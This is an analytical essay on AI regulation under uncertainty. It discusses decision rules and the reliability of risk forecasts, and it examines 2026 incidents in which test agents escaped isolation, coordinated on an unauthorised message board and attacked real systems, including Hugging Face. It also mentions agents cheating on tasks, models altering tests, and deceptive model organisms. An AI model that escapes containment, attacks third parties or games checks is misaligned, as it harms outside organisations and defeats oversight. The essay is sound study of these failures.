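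Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers objections to Gardiner and applies the debate to AI. One objection is that the conditions make the rule trivial, because of course people should remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein agrees that real cases are seldom like that, and thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He rejects many economists' objection that maximin makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk, because it assumes that people know the probabilities, and the rule is for people who don't. He has more sympathy with the objection that such total ignorance is rare, since regulators can often say at least that a risk is between 1% and 5%.

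His own advice is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what we would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option could yield between −5 and 10, and another between −6 and 15. Maximin favours the first. That choice is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but foolish if nobody would notice it. He also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad dangers whose probability may be as high as 90%. If the society follows maximin, it may spend all its resources on preventing one of the catastrophes and have none left for the dangers that will probably occur.

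Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "in general" a terrible idea for regulation, though attractive in some circumstances. Yet his 2024 essay concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He gives AI as one example and writes that if people end up taking too many precautions, "so be it". That is easy to accept for a policy that costs 2, but his warnings about forfeited gains make it hard to read as support for one that costs 20. He also points out that Gardiner's case for treating genetically modified crops this way, and Jon Elster's similar case about nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

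Minimax regret does count the forgone benefits, but with only two policies and two worlds, it always gives the same answer as expected value with p set at 50%. In the example, both rules switch from the strict to the light policy when C passes 15. So a legislator who uses minimax regret to avoid naming a probability has in effect chosen 50%, and Sunstein considers it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely.

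Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the rule's recommendation. Suppose that Congress, with C still at 20, also considers a ban that would prevent the catastrophe entirely and cost 35 in either world. In the hard world the smallest available loss is now 35, so the regret from light policy rises from 10 to 25. The largest regret from strict policy is still 20, and from the ban it is 35. The rule rejects the ban, but its recommendation switches from light policy to strict policy because the ban was considered, which is an odd property for a rule of rational choice.

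Both rules also depend on what counts as an outcome, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake shows. Adding iron acetate to the lake might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The lake's death would be a loss of 12, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5. Under maximin people should leave the lake alone, because the worst result of treating it is a dead lake and sick animals, a loss of 17. Under minimax regret they should treat it, because the largest regret from treatment is 5 and the largest from doing nothing is 7. Hansson accepts that leaving the lake alone is the cautious choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, and see its ability to recommend a precaution that might not work as an advantage.

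The losses of 60 and 50 in the AI example are averages over what might happen in the hard world. If the legislator considers individual outcomes instead, the worst under light policy is the catastrophe, a loss of 100. The worst under strict policy is a loss of 120, because the catastrophe can still happen after society has paid for the precautions. Maximin now favours light policy, even if C is only 2. Minimax regret now favours strict policy, because light policy is 80 worse if strict policy would have averted the catastrophe, and strict policy is never more than 20 worse. Both rules have reversed their recommendations, although the facts are the same. The break-even probability for expected value is still 67%.

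That stability is a good reason to prefer expected value, at least as a starting point. Apart from its need for p, the main objection to it is that it treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1, and many people think a catastrophe deserves more weight than that. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes views that give worst cases extra weight without ignoring the other cases. For example, a legislator who thinks the hard world has an even chance could weight it as if the chance were 70%, and so vote for strict policy even when C is 20. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, offers a practical reason to lean that way, which is that politicians tend to delay precautions when the burden is immediate and the benefit comes much later. The extra weight is a choice about values, though, and the legislator should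 be able to say how large it is.

### Whether anyone can supply the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think that deciding when caution is worthwhile requires a reliable estimate of the risk of extinction by AI, which nobody has. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from, but nobody has a comparable model for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

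Estimates of the risk varied widely in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median practised forecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the forecasters put it at 1% or more.

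In the worked example, such disagreement is enough to change the decision. A 3% chance of catastrophe under light policy corresponds to a p of 5%, because 60% of 5% is 3%. That is just below the 6.7% at which a policy costing 2 becomes worthwhile. A 12% chance corresponds to a p of 20%, well above that threshold, and a 1% chance to a p of less than 2%. The conversion is rough, because the forecasters were not assuming light policy, and their forecasts are four years old. Still, a legislator would vote for the policy if they sided with the most worried quarter of the experts, and against it if they sided with the median expert or the median practised forecaster.

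A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But exposing the fault would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

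Narayanan and Kapoor also see a danger in multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous loss. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. If the 100 in the example grows without limit while C stays the same, the break-even probability falls towards zero, and any policy that reduces the risk at all becomes worthwhile. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

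The usual reply is that a legislator can't avoid assuming a probability by declining to state one. Someone who votes against a policy that costs 2 and would cut the risk by 30 points is acting as if p were below 6.7%. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because nobody could quantify the risk. Leaving a risk out of a document meant to list a plant's dangers has much the same effect as setting it at zero.

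Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. He was happy to look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought ignorance gave no more reason to reject restrictions than to adopt them.

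This reply proves less than people sometimes want it to. An observer can infer a probability from almost any choice, even, Sunstein jokes, from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strange noises, but that doesn't make the probability any good. He quotes Elster's example of a political scientist pressed for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could produce a figure, but nobody would act on it.

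A break-even probability is more useful than a figure of that kind because a legislator can calculate it from the policy's costs and benefits without forecasting p. The legislator then has to judge only whether p is above or below it, and a rough range may be enough for that. Someone who thinks the probability of the hard world is between 10% and 50% should support the policy that costs 2 and oppose the one that costs 20. Sunstein recommends the same method for ordinary regulation. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall.

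The method fails when the range of plausible values for p is too wide. If p could be anything from 1% to 99%, either policy might be right, and uncertainty about C, b and the cut in risk also widens the range of possible break-even points. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the direction of AI policies' effects is uncertain, so the 30-point cut in the example could really be an increase. It then helps to argue about the individual questions behind the estimates. In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two sceptics of AI doom who have spent much of their careers on environmental risk recommend examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind figures that look precise. For example, people who will never agree on p might still agree on whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

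Part of the dispute is more about political principle than forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates to everyone else. A supporter of strict policy could count the loss of freedom as part of C, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a figure on it. A legislator who agrees with them will want p to be well above the break-even point before voting for a ban.

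### Spreading effort instead of choosing one assumption

Some decisions don't require choosing one assumption about how hard alignment is. A government that funds alignment research can divide the money among methods suited to different levels of difficulty, in proportion to how likely it thinks each level is. If it gives Anthropic's optimistic scenario a 20% chance, the intermediate one 50% and the pessimistic one 30%, half the budget goes to methods that would work if alignment is moderately hard.

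This division is exactly right if success matters equally in every scenario and each doubling of the effort devoted to a scenario does the same amount of good there. The benefit of a little more effort is then proportional to p/x, where p is the scenario's probability and x is its share of the budget. The best division makes that ratio equal across scenarios, so the shares match the probabilities. If extra effort never became less useful, it would be better to put the whole budget wherever the next dollar did the most good.

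Extra money would also make more difference in some scenarios than in others. The optimistic scenario needs little new research, so 20% of the budget would be far too much for it. In the worst versions of the pessimistic scenario, extra money for alignment would achieve little. Dividing the budget proportionally is a reasonable guard against relying on a single guess, but a government should then move money towards the scenarios where it could change the result.

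Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, calculate how far to rely on an AI that may be misaligned. In their model, a medical planner decides which facts about patients to show the AI, which then reports who needs treatment. More facts allow an aligned AI to give better advice and a misaligned one to do more harm. The planner can limit the harm by restricting how many patients the AI can affect. For example, if the planner knows that 25% of a population needs treatment, and the AI can only distinguish one particular 1% of patients from the rest, a misaligned AI can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly.

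A planner who is optimistic about the AI shows it everything. As the planner puts more weight on the worst case, they withdraw trust from one group of patients at a time, starting with those for whom the existing data already point clearly one way, until they show the AI nothing. The model assumes that a misaligned AI wants to do as much harm as possible, which is harsher than most accounts of misalignment. The model still shows that someone unsure whether an AI is aligned can rely on it for some things and not others.

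A law is harder to divide than a budget, since pausing half of all training runs wouldn't provide half the protection of pausing them all. But most strict policies combine several measures, which may not be equally good value. Suppose the package costing 20 has two parts. Independent testing of the most capable models costs 5 and provides 20 of the 30 points of risk reduction, while a general slowdown costs 15 and provides the other 10. The testing is worth its cost if the probability of the hard world is above 25%, but the slowdown isn't worth its cost even if the hard world is certain. A legislator who thinks the hard world has a 40% chance would reject the package, which needs 67%, and should ask for a separate vote on the testing.

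## How far AI organisations deserve distrust, and whether it matters if alignment is easy

Nobody can yet observe how hard it will be to align a superhuman AI, but AI organisations already have a track record. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that models they were testing had acted against real people or organisations, and each published an account of what went wrong. These incidents are also evidence about the models, but a legislator deciding how far to trust the people in charge should look at what they noticed, how soon they told anyone and whether they stopped.

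### What the organisations failed to notice

The most serious incident involved OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended to keep the models off the internet and isolated from one another, but both barriers failed. Between 11 and 13 July, the AI agents (models working through long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

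OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not realise that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents caused an outage. After finding that they had compromised a shared software service, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

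Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI linked the attack to its models, and it said so publicly a day later. OpenAI's technical report also shows that the company had trouble keeping track of what it was running. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

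OpenAI already had automated monitors that would probably have helped. It used them to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

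The test was also faulty. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR, a testing organisation that investigated the incident, found that many of the agents looking for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks. It can be hard to tell whether such a task has a solution, but the 198 unsolved tasks were a reasonable place to start checking.

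Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

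Anthropic contrasts itself with OpenAI by saying that it found these incidents through a proactive review. But it began the review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Casar (2026), the congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, even though Casar is not neutral.

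The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had its own incident after OpenAI published its warning. From 25 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which it deliberately gave models access to the live internet. It found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*.

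| Organisation | Start of the activity | How the organisation found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warning signs in May, attack on 11 July | Its own alert on 19 July, three days after the victim's announcement | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | A review from 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | Its own security team on 28 July | 4 August |

Each organisation told the public within about a week of understanding what had happened. The long delays at the two companies came earlier, while staff missed the signs or failed to pass them on. The table can't include incidents that somebody hid, so it doesn't prove that AI companies are honest. Still, a law requiring companies to report incidents would have done little to shorten the three-month delay at Anthropic, because nobody there knew there was anything to report.

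### Checking the companies' accounts

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible. But OpenAI did invite in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. Their report confirmed that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

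OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July onwards. The terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds, in a summary with the same title, that they did not assess how effective the safeguards were. So the investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but legislators can't learn from it why the warning in May went no further or whether OpenAI's new rules would have made a difference.

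OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but it also said it worried that its work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Any investigator who needs a company's permission to return will face the same pressure, however honest they are. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, which could take weeks or months.

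Anthropic's answers also left gaps. According to Casar, the company didn't release its logs or say how often in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. It also didn't say whether anyone had noticed odd activity in the test environments before 23 July. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. It promised to publish one, lightly redacted, and planned an independent review with METR.

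A company's first account of an incident may also be more favourable to the company than later ones. On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security along with two alignment problems. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company deserves credit for publishing the less flattering account, but a legislator who had read only the July one would have had the wrong impression.

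Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an external review of one section, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion could still have been right, but Anthropic itself later found a serious omission elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging that would have let staff review the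 conversations.

When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It still changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. That conclusion is sensible, and it applies equally to companies that have not searched.

The public knows about the problem with the filters because Anthropic chose to disclose it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to reveal. Thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected Anthropic to choose to describe them all. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anyone who ranks companies by the failures they admit will therefore put the most candid ones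 last, and executives elsewhere will learn to say less.

### When they stopped

The incidents did lead both companies to stop some work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and the company said the safety work had significantly delayed its research. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious records. For several weeks it also paused its riskier training environments, which are sets of tasks that models practise on.

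OpenAI also changed its rules about who can stop a test. If one of the most severe alerts goes off, responders should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue. On 27 June, the staff on call had let a test continue without understanding how serious the activity was.

The companies deserve credit for accepting delays, but August was a fairly easy time to stop. The evidence was no longer ambiguous, the public was watching, and each company's main rival had paused some of its own training. OpenAI did not stop after the alert in June, which was a better test of whether it would stop on weak evidence.

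Anthropic faced a similar test in the spring, when it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after fixing them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused the development of most new features. Nothing had publicly gone wrong, so this is better evidence of good judgement than anything either company did in August.

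Even so, the freeze covered only changes to the environments, not training as a whole. Some reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false positives, so the faults stayed in training longer. A company can take safety seriously and spend a lot of money on it, yet still miss where the problems are. The security effort overlooked tests run by outside partners, in which Claude models were already breaking into real systems that April.

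In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, all its earlier promises to pause development under certain conditions. Six months later it paused some work anyway, so a company may still pause after dropping its promise to do so.

There is a respectable argument for dropping the promise. If a company that is more careful than its rivals stops alone, the next powerful system may come from somebody who takes more risks, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens. Its managers may sincerely conclude that they should continue with a system they would prefer nobody to build yet. Withdrawing the promise is then more honest than leaving it in place and breaking it later.

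But if the argument is right, it is a serious problem for light policy, because every company could believe it is the careful one and none would stop. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it says the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a verifiable mechanism for coordinating its pace.

Outside ratings of AI companies are harsher than the companies' own descriptions. AI Lab Watch, a website that evaluates how AI companies handle safety, gave every company failing grades in almost every category, even before the events of the summer. If a pass requires precautions good enough for superintelligence, a company could be more careful than most software businesses and still fail. In that case, the grades are more a warning about what the companies plan to build than evidence that their staff are unusually careless.

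On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic will usually stop and tell the public once they know something has gone badly wrong. But it would be unwise to rely on them to notice in time, to apply safeguards everywhere they are needed, or to stop while they still have a reasonable case for continuing.

### If alignment turns out to be easy

The summer's failures suggest that carelessness matters even if alignment is easy. If ordinary methods work, careless companies can use them too, but in several of these failures the company already had something that would have helped and wasn't using it. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the tests, and Anthropic wasn't running its filters on the contractors' conversations. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and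 instructions of the public version of ChatGPT.

Companies have a good reason to remove some safeguards during a test, since they want to know what the underlying model can do, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching. A monitor that alerts a person doesn't have to make the model less capable, and OpenAI now requires one for tests of this kind on its more capable models.

Care can matter even more when safety methods are good, because the better a method works, the larger the share of the remaining failures that come from people not using it. Suppose a safety check catches 99% of dangerous faults, but staff run it on only 90% of their systems, and faults are equally common in all of them. They would miss about 11% of the faults. A perfect check would reduce this only to 10%, whereas running the existing one on every system would reduce it to 1%.

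People also make mistakes on easy problems when they do something for the first time. Steam pumps had not needed brakes, and the steam-powered vehicle that the French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 had none. He is said to have driven it into a wall. Brakes are a simple idea, but later builders could add them only because the first crash had not killed everyone.

Haste makes such omissions more likely. A developer might skip alignment work altogether because a rival is close. Anthropic's review backlog in the spring is a milder, real example. The company knew that faulty training environments encouraged bad behaviour and had tools for finding them, but it was producing new environments faster than its reviewers could check them.

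An optimist can reasonably reply that people can usually recover from mistakes on easy problems. In each of the summer's incidents, people eventually found out what had gone wrong and started to fix it. Companies also have a commercial reason to use any cheap and effective alignment method, since few customers want an AI that attacks other people's servers. If future failures are as easy to notice and fix as these were, careless companies will cause damage and embarrassment but not a catastrophe.

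That reply is convincing if "easy" also means that mistakes can be fixed. But if a cheap, simple method has to be in place the first time somebody runs a system powerful enough to resist correction, omitting it once may cause a failure that nobody can correct, so distrust matters a great deal. If models turn out aligned without any special effort, a careless company has no safety work to skip, and distrust on this ground hardly matters.

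The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has a different reason for distrust, which is that even well-aligned AI would leave a few companies with great power. The developers or users it obeys may have bad intentions. For example, a company that wanted to mislead a regulator would today need help from employees, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, whereas an obedient AI would do neither. Greater competence would make a company with bad intentions more dangerous.

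The best answer to Casper's worry about concentrated power is that strict policy may concentrate it further. Only the largest companies may be able to afford a demanding licence, and a government that controls the pace of AI could abuse that power too. People who worry mainly about power might therefore prefer several competing developers and firm limits on what companies and governments may do with AI.

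This answer counts against some strict policies, but it doesn't show that companies need no outside control, since competition law is itself outside control. Dividing power among more companies could also make each of them more careless, because competition is one of the main reasons developers hurry. Before choosing a remedy, a legislator has to decide whether concentrated power or carelessness is the more serious reason for distrust.

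### Two policies for people who distrust AI companies

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has tried to estimate how much a better response would reduce the danger. He describes five plans, labelled A to E, for different levels of political will to deal with the problem. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% for plan A, with the most political will, and 75% for plan E, with the least. These figures are his own judgements, and nobody has a way to test them.

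If Greenblatt is even roughly right, people's choices can change the risk more than tenfold. Someone who thinks alignment is much easier than he does could divide both his figures by ten, which would put the risk at 0.7% with the most political will and 7.5% with the least. That difference is still large when the loss might be permanent. Someone who thinks models will be aligned by default would expect political will to make almost no difference.

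Distrust of AI companies supports giving outsiders legal power over them. If a company's staff are likely to let a doubtful test continue, the law can let somebody else stop it. The same law would bind the company's rivals, at least within that country, which answers a careful company's argument against stopping alone. Legal power can also force a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. Casar considered the response to his letter insufficient. The Alabama attorney general's office, which is investigating the Hugging Face attack, sent OpenAI a subpoena, which is harder to answer selectively than a letter.

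The other policy is to make safety measures so easy that even a careless company will adopt them. Anthropic recommends several such measures to outside testers. Before a test, staff should confirm that the environment is sealed and that each task has a solution. The instructions should state what the model must not touch, and a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough or a long delay. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to these practices, so some of them may spread through contracts before any government acts.

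Cheap measures can reduce risk more than thorough ones if more companies adopt them. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. If only two companies adopt a thorough measure that eliminates their own risk, the overall chance falls to 27%. If all five adopt a cheap measure that halves their risk, it falls to 23%. The thorough measure would lower it to 19% if a third company adopted it, and to zero if the law made all five do so.

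The example favours compulsion if governments can enforce it and undemanding measures if they can't. The choice also depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, an undemanding measure might remove most of the danger, so even a legislator who distrusts the companies could get a good deal of protection without a slowdown. If alignment is hard, the same measure may reduce each company's risk only from 10% to 9%, which would achieve little even if all five adopted it. Distrust alone therefore doesn't justify strict policy, but the case for strict policy is much stronger when the methods a careless company would accept are not good enough.

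Organisations may also fail to use a measure even when it is inexpensive. OpenAI had already paid for its monitors and was running them elsewhere in the company when it left them off the July tests. Safeguards are more likely to stay in use when staff are busy if they run automatically and staff need permission to turn them off. Anthropic is building controls of this kind to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

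Compulsion depends on competent enforcers, and AISI's record is mixed. It had public money, specialist staff and no product to sell, but it began a test four days after OpenAI's warning, and the test went wrong in a similar way. Its security team noticed within three days, far sooner than Anthropic had.

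## What would show that alignment is turning out easier

If alignment is easy, cheap safeguards may protect the public from careless companies, and some researchers now think it is easier than they feared. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, the new estimate holds even if alignment research makes no further progress.

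If Dalrymple changed his mind that much only because of new evidence, the evidence would have to be between 8 and 19 times as likely in a world where AI doesn't cause extinction as in one where it does. Likewise, a sign that alignment is easy should change a legislator's mind only if it is more likely in the benign world than in the hard one, however encouraging it looks. The benign world also requires careful organisations, but it is simpler to assume for now that they will be careful, so that the outcome depends only on alignment.

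### Why some researchers have become more optimistic

In 2019 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether people could ever get AI to understand human values. The leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which would have taught it nothing about what people care about. Language models start by learning from human writing. Anthropic can train Claude on written principles only because the model already has some grasp of words such as "helpful" and "harmless".

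This is good evidence against a version of the hard world in which developers cannot get a machine to understand what people want. It is much weaker evidence against a version in which models understand what people want but, like con artists, do not care.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses what models care about. It points out that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but no longer controlled whether they did once they invented condoms. The reply argues that most people still want children, usually their own genetic children, so evolution's "training" carried over to the modern world fairly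 well.

The comparison with evolution is too loose to settle much. The experiments on instructions are more relevant, but researchers would expect similar results whether alignment is easy or hard. The worrying cases are those where disobedience would further a model's goals, and disobeying a request to translate a sentence would not.

Garriga-Alonso's argument that developers can learn from their failures depends on gradual progress. He expects that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, because models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved very smoothly. Anthropic's most recent measurements, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, are consistent with this, since the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI.

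If alignment is hard but the trouble starts only when models overtake people, progress so far would probably still be smooth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are particularly likely at that point, because a model more powerful than humans has many more ways to act, including ways to deceive them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in models' abilities and tendencies as a limitation of its risk assessment.

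Researchers can also produce misbehaviour on purpose, to find out how easily a fault arises and which remedies work. They call the deliberately faulty models "model organisms", after the fruit flies that biologists breed. Much of the early evidence that models can blackmail or deceive people comes from such experiments. If the behaviour took researchers a lot of effort to produce, it is only weak evidence that alignment is hard. But a remedy that removes a planted fault may not remove one that nobody knows about.

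Dalrymple is also optimistic because weaker but trustworthy models might help people supervise stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that the basic versions of this had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into it than he had hoped.

### Whether AI could align its successors

The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares proposes a plan based on this idea. Developers would start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take human experts 12 months, and whose work people can still check. They would ask it to build a successor that is trustworthy on 24-month tasks. Each successor would then build the next, so no system would ever have to align one much smarter than itself.

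An AI that can manage only 12-month tasks may struggle to judge 24-month ones. The author suggests having many copies work together to grade one successor, or using questions whose answers the grader already knows. For example, the grader could ask the successor to forecast events that have already happened but that the successor doesn't know about.

Readers of the essay doubted that anybody could check the work that matters. One reader noted that Claude still cheats on hour-long tasks. People can see whether Claude altered the tests to cheat on a programming task, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change makes an AI more obedient or only better at avoiding supervision. Another reader recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was holding a ball because the human graders couldn't see the difference. Graders might mistake a bad alignment plan for a good one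 in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with it. The essay sees no reason why a system trained to follow instructions on one-year research tasks would disobey on similar tasks, but admits that the system might already be scheming by then. So the disagreement is about whether the first AI in the chain, on which all the later ones depend, is honest.

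### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can already do some of this work. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix one fault at a time in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past the model's training.

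An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. Agents on the same team could see one another's scores and copy what worked, and they continued for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

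For example, if training raised a model's honesty score from 40% to 85%, it closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each fault. The leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most also did well in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Methods developed against only one benchmark didn't carry over to others.

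Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the proposals of six researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, so Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison. They acknowledge that researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

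A smaller experiment more closely resembled the plan for aligning successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

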